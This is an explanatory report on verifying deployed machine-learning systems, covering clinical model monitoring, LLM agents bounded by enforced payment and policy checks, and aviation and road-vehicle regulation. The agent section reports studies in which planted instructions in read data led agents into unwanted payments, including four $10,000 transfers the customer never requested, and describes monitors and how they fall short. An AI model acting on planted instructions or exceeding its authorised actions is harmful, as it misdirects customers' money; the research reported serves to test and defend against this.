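A deployed model is hardest to verify when it works by prompting people to act. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to its predictions with fluids and medication. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 60 percent risk, and treatment prevents half of the expected 60 cases. Only 30 patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk, and more effective treatment would make the apparent error larger.

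A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer and uses a model to select those expected to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients now die even sooner. The survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, so the model's AUC stays high or improves.

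Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they analyse, the same change in AUC can indicate benefit or harm. When a hospital starts using a model to treat only high-risk patients, a falling AUC means that the model helped if the hospital previously treated nobody, but did harm if it previously treated everybody. They also show that if the predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after deployment, using the model has not changed outcomes. A monitor that tracks only accuracy could therefore lead a hospital to withdraw a useful model or keep a harmful one.

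### Monitoring patients who were not treated

One response is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model has not altered. They are not typical patients, because doctors tend to treat those with high predicted risks. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, work out when this approach is valid. The monitor should compare patients with the same predicted risk, for example by checking whether about 20 percent of those with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the outcome. One of two conditions must also hold:

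- Among patients with the same prediction and the same other recorded factors, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment.
- Doctors do use information missing from the records, but the resulting bias stays constant over time, so it cancels out when the monitor compares the present with the past.

The researchers built a version of CUSUM for this purpose and tested it in simulations. When the risk rose most among high-risk patients, heavy reliance on the model substantially delayed the alarm, because doctors treated nearly everyone in that group and few untreated patients remained to reveal the problem. In another simulation, doctors began to give more weight to unrecorded information just as the model's performance declined. This broke the second condition and cut the chance of detecting the decline by 30 percent.

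Feng and colleagues also applied the method to past records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea after surgery. They set the false-alarm probability at 20 percent and began monitoring in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, although the chart suggested the change had begun in May. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The alarm could not show which of these had caused the change.

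*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares other remedies for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The hospital can schedule a follow-up appointment for patients at high risk. One remedy is to weight patients by how unlikely their treatment was. If only a fifth of high-risk patients go without an appointment, each of those patients counts as five. But the weights become huge if doctors almost always follow the model. Another remedy is to assign some appointments at random, so that the probabilities of treatment are known and not too extreme.

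In simulations, a monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a decline in the model's performance and sometimes among the slowest. Randomisation helped only in some scenarios. The most reliable method checked whether predictions were overconfident in any group of patients. It needs no weights, but its result is harder to interpret. All of these methods require accurate treatment records, and some rely on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

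Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or wards to use a model or not, then comparing how their patients do. Such a trial measures the model's benefit directly, even when its predictions alter the outcomes. But a trial can take years, and by the time it ends, the patients or the model may have changed.

### How many organisations monitor their models

Much of the research on monitoring is about methods that don't need the correct answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 research and industry sources and found that nearly half proposed such methods. Only about 13 percent of the sources included an evaluation in industry, and most of the rest relied on laboratory tests or small demonstrations. The review also warns that the drift some of these methods detect may not affect performance.

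Monitoring of any kind is far from universal. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1 percent of US hospitals with machine learning models evaluated and monitored them after installation in 2024. The share that checked accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 62.6 percent in 2023 to 70.7 percent in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 percent. These figures may overstate how many hospitals verify their models. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes a survey that asked what proportion of models a hospital had evaluated through monitoring after installation, so a hospital that only watched for drift could count itself as monitoring. Manufacturers do not necessarily monitor the models either. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent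 of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Bank supervisors also expect monitoring. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, revised in April 2026, includes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but gives no figures on how many banks do this.

### Why each update restarts the count

Evidence applies only to the version it came from, so frequent updates leave little time to test each version. If the hospital in the sensitivity example installs a new version every three months, it sees only 26 true cases per version. With a 5 percent limit on false alarms, it would notice a fall in sensitivity from 85 to 75 percent less than half the time. Pooling data from several versions gives the hospital more cases but can hide a bad update. If 65 cases come from earlier versions with 85 percent sensitivity and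 26 come from a new one with 75 percent, the pooled figure is 82 percent, which could easily be chance variation around 85.

If a vendor updates a model without telling its customers, they do not know when to restart the count. The tools that check a model can also be updated without notice. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses clinical systems whose outputs a second AI system judges. If the approval rate drops after an update to either system, the clinical system may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Having the judge rescore a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled can reveal whether it has changed, but not whether it is reliable on current patients. To check that, clinicians need to review new cases, including some that the judge approved.

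Retraining can also build the effects of a model's predictions into its successor. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls this performative bias. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts survival for patients with severe lung failure. A hospital uses a blood-oxygenating machine only for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of surviving. The model gives patients who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance, so they do not get the machine, and they die. A model retrained on these records predicts that such patients have no chance of surviving, even if better machines could now save some of them.

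### The case for updating anyway

Old evidence about an unchanged model stays relevant only while the world stays much the same. The National Academies argue in Finding 3-3 that systems in open worlds, where unfamiliar things keep appearing, need an "outer loop". Operators detect something new, such as a new type of vehicle, work out what it is, collect data on it and retrain the system to handle it. They may also have to change how the system plans a path around the new type. Without this loop, a system would keep making the same error, however well its developers had tested it.

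Results from the nausea model give some support for updating. When Feng and colleagues retrained it after every 10 patients, its AUC recovered from 59 to 63 percent, and the monitor detected no change in how well predicted risks matched outcomes. An AUC of 63 percent is still poor, and the comparison with the unchanged model is imperfect because monitoring of the retrained model began only in October 2020. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, retraining delayed or prevented alarms, often because it corrected the model before the monitor had enough data to detect a decline.

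That experiment verified the updating process rather than any single version. The claim was that whichever version was running would estimate risk accurately. This is a reasonable way to reconcile updating with monitoring, but it is a weaker guarantee for a patient whose risk is estimated by a bad version before the monitor can detect it. The researchers also had to reserve 60 percent of the new cases for monitoring, leaving only 40 percent for retraining.

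Operators can reduce the risk by running a new version silently beside the old one before switching, which Solozobov describes as standard practice at large payment processors. This can save much of the work of establishing correct answers. Suppose two versions of a disease model score the same 10,000 patients and disagree on 200. Doctors need to review only those 200 to learn which version catches more true cases, because the versions give the same answers on the rest. If the new version catches 12 cases that the old one missed and misses 5 that the old one caught, it catches 7 more overall. But this comparison does not measure how many cases both versions missed. If the old version has declined since its last full test, the new one could be better and still fall short of the original standard.

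## Do language models and agents change the problem?

Doctors can compare two versions of a disease model by reviewing the cases on which the versions disagree. This is much harder with a large language model (LLM), a network trained on vast amounts of text to answer requests in words, because two good answers to the same question may have almost no sentences in common. Banks and clinics use LLMs to give advice and, as agents, to carry out tasks by sending commands to other software. Advice is harder to guarantee than a disease model's predictions. Actions are in some ways easier to guarantee, because conventional software can check each command before it takes effect.

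### Open tasks, missing criteria and varying answers

A pedestrian detector has one task, but people can ask a language model for almost anything. Developers can recover part of an operational design domain by restricting the model's tasks. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes Ryt Bank, a licensed Malaysian bank whose customers can make payments by typing a request in ordinary language. The system first sorts each message into one of six kinds, such as a payment or a general question. But a language model does the sorting, and it can misjudge whether a request belongs to the domain.

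Many tasks also lack a written criterion for a correct answer. *PROBE* (2026), a study of a simulated flight-booking agent, sets 20 rules for the agent's behaviour. Code can check 16 of them, but the other four need judgement, for example about whether the customer explicitly agreed to a change. In medicine, an answer can meet a written standard and still be harmful. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which a language model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99 percent of cases but included actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice at least partly in 59 percent of those visits, although follow-up found no injury to patients from it.

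The same request can produce different outputs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, set this randomness to its minimum and gave an airline customer-service agent 50 simulated tasks, five times each. The agent, which used a small and fairly old model, succeeded in 29.6 percent of attempts but succeeded all five times on only 8 percent of tasks. Some of the variation may come from a second language model, which played the customer. In 78 percent of the failures, no software reported an error, so an operator would have had no sign that the booking records were wrong.

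This variation changes how testers calculate a failure rate. For a fixed image classifier, the failure rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. For a language model, each input x contributes only part of its probability:

P(failure) = Σ P(x) × P(wrong answer, given x).

Testers therefore have to repeat each case to estimate the last term. A model that handles a request correctly 90 percent of the time will usually pass a single test, but it will pass five in a row only 59 percent of the time.

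The supplier may also change the model. Chua and colleagues give suppliers' update schedules as one reason Ryt Bank built its own model. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how much a change of model can matter. When one language model checked an airline agent's actions against the company's policy, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 38 percent of tasks. The figure fell to 16 percent when a different model did the checking.

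The National Academies judged that existing verification methods cannot be scaled up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and agents. The evidence from 2026 supports that judgement. Language models are usually far larger than any network in that year's verification competition, and even a faster verifier would need a precise postcondition for a property like "gives good medical advice". Researchers have made more progress by leaving the model unverified and proving properties of the actions it may take.

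### A contract for a payment agent

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices and pays suppliers through a payment tool. The tool can enforce a contract on each payment of amount a from an account with balance B:

- Precondition: the payee is on the approved list, a is above zero and at most $5,000, and a is no more than B.
- Postcondition: the bank returns a confirmation number, and the new balance is B − a.

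If the account holds $20,000 and the agent pays an approved supplier $1,840, the new balance should be $18,160. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and tries to pay $18,400, the tool rejects the payment. The postcondition can detect an error only after the money has left, so it needs a corrective action, such as blocking further payments until a person has checked the account. The design resembles runtime assurance, with the agent in place of the complex controller.

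Now suppose the invoice was for 1,840 Hong Kong dollars, about 235 US dollars, and the agent pays 1,840 US dollars. The payee is approved, the amount is under the limit and the balance falls by the expected sum, so the payment passes every check. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that buy and sell, lists unit conversion among the ways an agent can reason correctly about a transaction and still issue the wrong one. The company could add a check against the invoice's amount and currency, but the agent could still pay an invoice that the supplier had withdrawn, unless the tool had a reliable record of withdrawals.

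*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money this kind of error can misdirect. In its example, a company approves four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, with one alternative recipient for each, and allows the agent to switch at most one payout to its alternative. The company then decides to switch the 12-unit payout, but the payment system cannot confirm this decision before the payments are due. If the agent switches a 4-unit payout instead, 12 units go to the old recipient and 4 to a wrong new one. This misdirects 16 of the 24 units, although every payment has an approved recipient, an approved amount and a valid signature.

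No check could stop this without also blocking a plan the company had approved, because the payment system has no evidence of which plan is current. A well-chosen limit can still reduce the worst case. A cap on the total value of switched payouts would have to be at least 12 units, which would let a faulty agent switch all three small payouts and misdirect the full 24. Limiting the agent to one switch keeps the worst case at 16. If the payments can wait until the system has confirmed the plan, the risk disappears.

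### How well do enforced rules work?

Yu and colleagues tested whether a company's written policy can be turned into such checks automatically. A language model proposes rules, and conventional software then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. In one case, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer before any action into a rule that also blocked the lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Without the conventional software, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline agent could never have worked.

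With the checked rules in place, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for a retail agent. Neither agent completed significantly fewer tasks. But these figures include only breaches of the clauses that the researchers had encoded, and they had encoded one incorrectly. A rule against changing the flights on a basic-economy booking also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allows. The hand-written rules used for scoring had the same flaw, so they counted those upgrades as violations.

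In a simulated bank account, the rules allowed payments only to people whom the customer had named or paid before. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent, though the difference could be chance because there were only 16 different tasks. One refusal blocked a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. When the researchers planted false instructions in the data that the agent read, the rules stopped every transfer to the attacker's account, but they were too loose to stop unwanted payments to people the customer already knew, which the agent made in 8 of 288 runs. With a different model, the agent sent a known payee four payments of $10,000 when the customer had only asked a question.

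He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, add a proof before the agent acts. Their system works as follows:

1. The language model writes a plan in the form of a flowchart of software calls.
2. A verifier checks that every call meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a booking without checking whether the customer has already flown.
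3. If the plan fails, the model tries to repair it, up to eight times.
4. A monitor checks each call again during execution and blocks any that would break a rule. The plan then shows the agent what else it can do.

The last step is necessary because an agent may depart from its plan, and some plans never fully pass verification. In one experiment with 50 airline tasks, verifying plans alone left 12 violations, and adding the monitor removed them all. Across 207 tasks and four language models, the full system had no violations. The table gives results for the strongest of the four, Claude Opus 4.6, and includes a filter in which a second language model judges each proposed action.

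| Safeguard | Airline tasks completed without a violation | Airline violations | Retail tasks completed without a violation | Retail violations | Cost per airline task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 11 | 46% | 17 | $0.32 |
| Second model as judge | 54% | 11 | 39% | 16 | $0.33 |
| Proved plan and monitor | 88% | 0 | 90% | 0 | $0.80 |

The monitor guarantees only that the agent doesn't break the encoded rules, because it blocks exactly what the scoring counts as violations. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Obeying the rules did not ensure that the agent completed its task. On a third set of tasks, involving files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30 percent without safeguards and 19 percent with the full system. Most of the lost completions had broken a rule, since only 12 percent of tasks had been completed without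 a violation when there were no safeguards.

All three research teams used the same simulated airline, where added checks are unusually likely to help. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the airline's booking software does not enforce its own cancellation rules, and that an unchecked agent made a wrongful change in 54 of 100 runs. Reddy and colleagues raised their agent's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent with four simple rules, but found little benefit in a retail setting where the software already enforced its own rules. Much of the gain may therefore come from checks that a well-built booking system would already include. One of the four rules was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while another was right only 5 percent of the time.

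### Filters that use a second model

An output filter reads a model's answer or proposed action and blocks it if it looks unacceptable. When no code can express the criterion, the filter usually has to be another language model acting as a judge, which can also make mistakes. In the table above, the judge did not change the number of airline violations and prevented only one retail violation, while the share of retail tasks the agent completed at all fell from 54 to 43 percent.

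The filter Yu and colleagues tested did better. It read the whole conversation before each proposed change and blocked 173 of 347 changes. The agent succeeded about as often as with fixed rules, but each task took 74 percent longer. Fixed rules are therefore better wherever code can express the requirement, which leaves filters for questions such as whether a customer really agreed.

### Results in use

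Ryt Bank's assistant has more than 50,000 users and handles about 80,000 transactions a month. Its developers tested it on 2,000 conversations. In records of actual use, they found invented or incorrect statements in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases, mostly in answers to general questions. For payments and similar tasks, the bank tolerates a rate of up to 0.5 percent, or up to 400 faulty drafts a month at its current volume. The bank relies on conventional checks and the customer's approval of each payment to catch them. US guidance on model risk does not cover such systems, although in November 2026 the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued a separate framework for its examiners.

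Approval works fairly well for payments because customers know whom they mean to pay. Patients usually do not know their diagnosis. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the data to trace where accuracy was lost:

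| Who describes the case | Who names the condition | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, in one complete message | The model | 95% |
| Patients, in one message | The model | 83% |
| Patients, in a conversation | The model | 64% |
| Patients, in a conversation | The patient | 34% |

People with a language model did no better than people without one. More realistic test conversations would have revealed about half of the fall in performance, but the rest appeared only when people made the decision. The study used older models such as GPT-4o. Newer ones may give clearer explanations, but showing that would require another test with people.

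Health workers can also struggle to judge a model's advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant rise in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. The workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctors' plans.

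In Kenyan clinics, too, an AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions, as rated by experts, without clearly improving patients' health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits. Devex reports that clinicians who used the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Experts again rated the notes and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a 95 percent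 confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

The trial found no sign that the tool harmed patients, but it was too small to determine whether it helps them. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the US broadcaster NPR (republished by Michigan Public, 2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 patients because treatment failures are rare in primary care. Enrolling that many at the trial's rate would take more than three years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model by then.

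## What do aviation and road regulators accept in place of a guarantee?

Aviation and road regulators have to decide about learned models without the evidence a guarantee would need. Aviation regulators mainly limit the harm a model's errors could cause. Road regulators rely more on the manufacturer's argument that its vehicles are safe, and on recalls when that argument proves wrong.

### Aviation caps what may depend on a model

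SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, are jointly writing a standard for learned systems. Its US name is ARP6983 and its European name is ED-324. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, describes three limits in the draft:

1. The draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and training must end before the model enters service.
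2. Developers cannot use it if the hazard analysis puts the component above development assurance level C, the grade for major failures.
3. Once deployed, the model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

The draft equates safety with meeting performance thresholds and accepts some error, so a runway detector could miss a few runways and still count as "correct".

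The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of December 31, 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, is due in June 2027.

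The committee set its cap at level C because its members, who include regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Although the committee did not derive the cap from the limits of testing, it fits what testing can show. At level C, the limit is about one major failure per 100,000 flight hours, so the 3/n rule requires 300,000 hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft flying eight hours a day would need about a year to reach that total. At level B, where the limit is a hundred times lower, the same fleet would need about a century.

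### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set a similar cap in a March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B for now, because operators have little experience with them and there is no accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. EASA is stricter than the draft standard on air traffic control software, because it excludes the second-strictest grade, which the draft covers.

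Below the cap, EASA asks for "learning assurance". Nobody can trace a model's parameters to requirements, so developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the data and the training. They must also show that the finished model performs as specified, copes with small disturbances and works on data it has not seen. The declared operational domain partly replaces traceability, because a reviewer can check whether the model produced an output under conditions for which its developers had evidence.

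Developers then have to connect the model's measured error to the safety assessment. One method that EASA suggests starts with the error on the data used to build the model and adds a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between that error and the error on new data:

error in use ≤ error on known data + generalisation gap.

If a model errs on 1 percent of known cases and its developers can show that its expected error in use is at most half a percentage point higher, that expected error is at most 1.5 percent. Such errors are averages, as EASA points out, so a model could stay within 1.5 percent overall and still fail on every landing approach facing a low sun. EASA also acknowledges that relating machine learning probabilities to a safety analysis is still difficult.

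EASA also recognises that redundancy can provide less protection than expected. If a design relies on two independent components, the developer should check that their errors are uncorrelated. Butler and Finelli showed that this check can take as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate.

Another difficulty is that the objectives describe results rather than methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's operation into requirements for its neural networks. Developers can therefore try new techniques, but two developers could reasonably disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

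### What EASA requires of monitors and alarms

The concept paper asks for three kinds of runtime monitoring. The system should be able to check that:

- its inputs stay within the declared domain, in both their range and their distribution
- its outputs stay within the specified limits on performance
- its confidence in each output stays above a specified level.

EASA considers the first check relatively easy for simple inputs, such as a table of sensor readings, but much more complicated for camera images, for which it suggests out-of-distribution detection. None of the three objectives sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate. The monitors in Dario and colleagues' landing study made similar checks but missed about half of the errors and rejected many correct outputs. A developer could therefore have all three kinds of monitor and still have a system that is neither safe enough nor available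 enough.

EASA distinguishes the conditions a learned component is designed for from those the whole system is designed for, which may be broader. The required response depends on which set of conditions the input falls outside. Suppose a landing system uses a neural network designed to read camera images in clear weather, and can also land in light fog using satellite positioning. Light fog is outside the network's design conditions but within the system's, so the system should continue with satellite positioning. In conditions that neither method can handle, EASA expects an alert and a procedure that keeps the aircraft safe.

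EASA also accepts that developers may not be able to explain a model or assure its training completely. They must then decide whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. The main example, essentially runtime assurance, is to monitor the output, disable the learned function when something is wrong, and have a traditional backup take over. The backup may have to be independent of the model, and pilots may get a switch to turn the function off. Such protection can make up for gaps in learning assurance, but not for a missing safety assessment.

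After a failure, a system that works with a pilot should also diagnose the problem, propose a solution and help carry it out. That is reasonable when a sensor stops working, but much harder when a network identifies a taxiway as the runway with high confidence, because the system may have no sign that anything has failed. These objectives also don't specify how quickly the system must respond, so the developer has to show that the backup takes over soon enough.

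For continual verification, EASA asks developers to record enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs before and during any deviation from expected behaviour. Developers should use these records to look for drift and declining performance. Airborne systems also need a crash-resistant memory for accident investigators. Engineers can sometimes use the recordings to check whether the outputs were correct. For example, they could compare a network's estimate of the runway's position with the position they later calculate from navigation data.

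### From guidance to European rules

EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07 of November 10, 2025, would turn much of this into detailed specifications and bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields, such as aircraft design or airports. Until then, EASA can set conditions for individual products based on its concept paper.

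Some pilots want stricter limits. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports the European Cockpit Association's view that systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, and that the label "AI" does not justify less control. Taken literally, the first requirement would exclude most neural networks, including ones that passed every performance test. EASA is more permissive because it lets monitoring and a backup compensate for some of what developers cannot explain.

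EASA has begun to look beyond these limits in a new version of the concept paper, released for comment in June (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the paper's opening chapters, explains that a person could oversee such a system from a distance and step in only after an alert. Alternatively, a separate system could monitor it. Both arrangements make safety depend heavily on the alarm. If the model fails silently, the remote person gets no alert, and an automatic overseer helps only if it can detect errors that the model's own monitors miss.

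### The FAA starts with individual products

The FAA's 2024 roadmap sets out principles, and the agency works out the details with each applicant in an "issue paper", which records how a product with novel features can comply with existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this approach "applications first", in contrast to Europe's "standards first".

The main example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose a level D function, whose failure would have only a minor effect, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted a description of the network and its operational domain, details of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA agreed that this kind of evidence could show compliance. The approval is a useful precedent,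 but not much of one for functions that a pilot relies on in an emergency.

The FAA also separates "learned" systems, whose training has ended, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and will start with learned systems. Its main disagreement with the draft standard, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the model that goes into the aircraft. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, expected error, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in its input, and for how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants would then have to show that the deployed model meets these requirements.

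The FAA has good reason for this emphasis, because underspecification means that evidence about the training process cannot establish how a particular model will behave. But direct measurement is limited by sampling, and a sound process can reveal faults in the data that testing would miss because the test set shares them. Both kinds of evidence seem necessary, even for the modest functions that regulators now allow.

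### Safety cases and standards for road vehicles

No road regulator has a cap like aviation's. Driverless taxis already depend on learned perception for tasks in which an error could kill someone. Their makers defend this mainly with a safety case. The best-known US standard for safety cases is UL 4600, first published in 2020 and revised in 2023. Philip Koopman led its drafting.

UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to write a safety case, which is an argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, but does not prescribe a test or a crash rate. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address, such as unusual road users, sensor faults and maintenance, and an independent assessor looks for gaps. The manufacturer must also define indicators that would show, once the vehicle is in service, that a claim was wrong. Suppose the safety case assumes that the detector loses track of a pedestrian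 no more than once in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet's records show a higher rate, the manufacturer has to revise the argument or the vehicle, even if nobody has been hurt. This approach is limited because the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses most of its evidence, and because no US federal rule requires one.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed while its software mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or limiting the conditions in which the system may operate, and they search for unknown ones through testing and road experience. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Deciding when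 to stop is the hardest part, because they don't know how many hazardous situations they have yet to find.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to AI, including how to specify and check datasets and what to monitor after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before there is enough agreement or experience for a full standard. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

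### Recall as correction after the event

In the United States, car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover features such as brakes and airbags, but none of them tests how well a car drives itself, and the federal government does not approve models before sale. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless services. The federal regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after vehicles are on the road. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles and fix the defect, as Cruise did in 2023.

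Waymo's recall over school buses shows how this works for a learned system. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights. In September 2025, someone filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a bus that was letting children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 illegal passes in roughly the first three months of the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The recall consisted of that update, so no car had to visit a garage.

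The correction was quick by the standards of the car industry, and no child was hurt. But much of the evidence came from cameras on the buses. The cars gave no sign of an error because their software registered each manoeuvre as normal. The update did not fully solve the problem, and Austin's school district recorded further violations afterwards. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry.

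Such a fix is hard to confirm under the 3/n rule. Nineteen violations in 13 weeks is about 1.5 a week. If the amount of driving stayed the same, two school weeks without a violation would show that the rate had fallen. Showing a 99 percent drop would take about 200 such weeks, or more than five school years. Staged tests with real buses could provide evidence much sooner, but only about the situations the testers thought to stage.

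### Approval before use

Most European countries, Japan and many others approve vehicle types before sale under regulations agreed at the United Nations. Regulation 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping since 2021, is unusually specific about what must follow an alarm. The system prompts the driver to take over and must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop the car itself. That is ample time for the average driver in the take-over studies, but not for the slowest.

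A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general and require a safety case, physical tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and reporting from vehicles in use. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote in June. Regulations adopted in June normally take effect the following January at the earliest, so manufacturers could not yet rely on this one in December 2026. A parallel version is meant for countries such as the United States that do not require approval before sale.

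Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Under the Act, a government authority will decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and a company will be answerable for how the vehicle drives. To be approved, a car that may hand control to a person must give that person enough time to take over and deal safely with someone who does not respond. The Act also provides for monitoring vehicles in use, penalties and independent investigation of incidents. Much of the detail depends on later regulations. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and has brought forward a permit scheme for pilot passenger services to spring 2026.

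### Safer on average, or safe against each known hazard?

These regimes do not settle how safe a driverless car has to be. One view is that it is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than human drivers do. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, makes the best-known case for this view. It compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in almost all of its scenarios.

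Roughly 40,000 people have died on US roads each year in recent years. If driverless cars covered a tenth of the miles with 10 percent fewer deaths per mile, they would prevent about 400 deaths a year. A regulator who delayed them until every known hazard was under control would be accepting those deaths, although nobody would blame the regulator. Waymo's low injury rate gives this argument some real-world support.

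The opposing view is that a good average safety record does not excuse a hazard the manufacturer knows about and could fix. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus gets a fine, even after years without a crash. An average can also hide the shift of risk that Koopman warns about. If a fleet prevented ten injuries among drunk drivers and their passengers but caused two among schoolchildren, the children's parents would have good reason to object. US recall law fits this view, since a defect can pose an unreasonable risk even in a vehicle that is safer than most.

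Timing also favours this second view, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a new vehicle cannot yet observe its death rate. RAND estimates that showing the rate is below the human one takes about 275 million miles without a death. The manufacturer can already show how the vehicle handles school buses, fog and people lying in the road. But no list of hazards is complete, and a vehicle that handles every listed hazard could still crash more often than people do, so a regulator also needs to check its average safety record once the fleet has driven enough miles.

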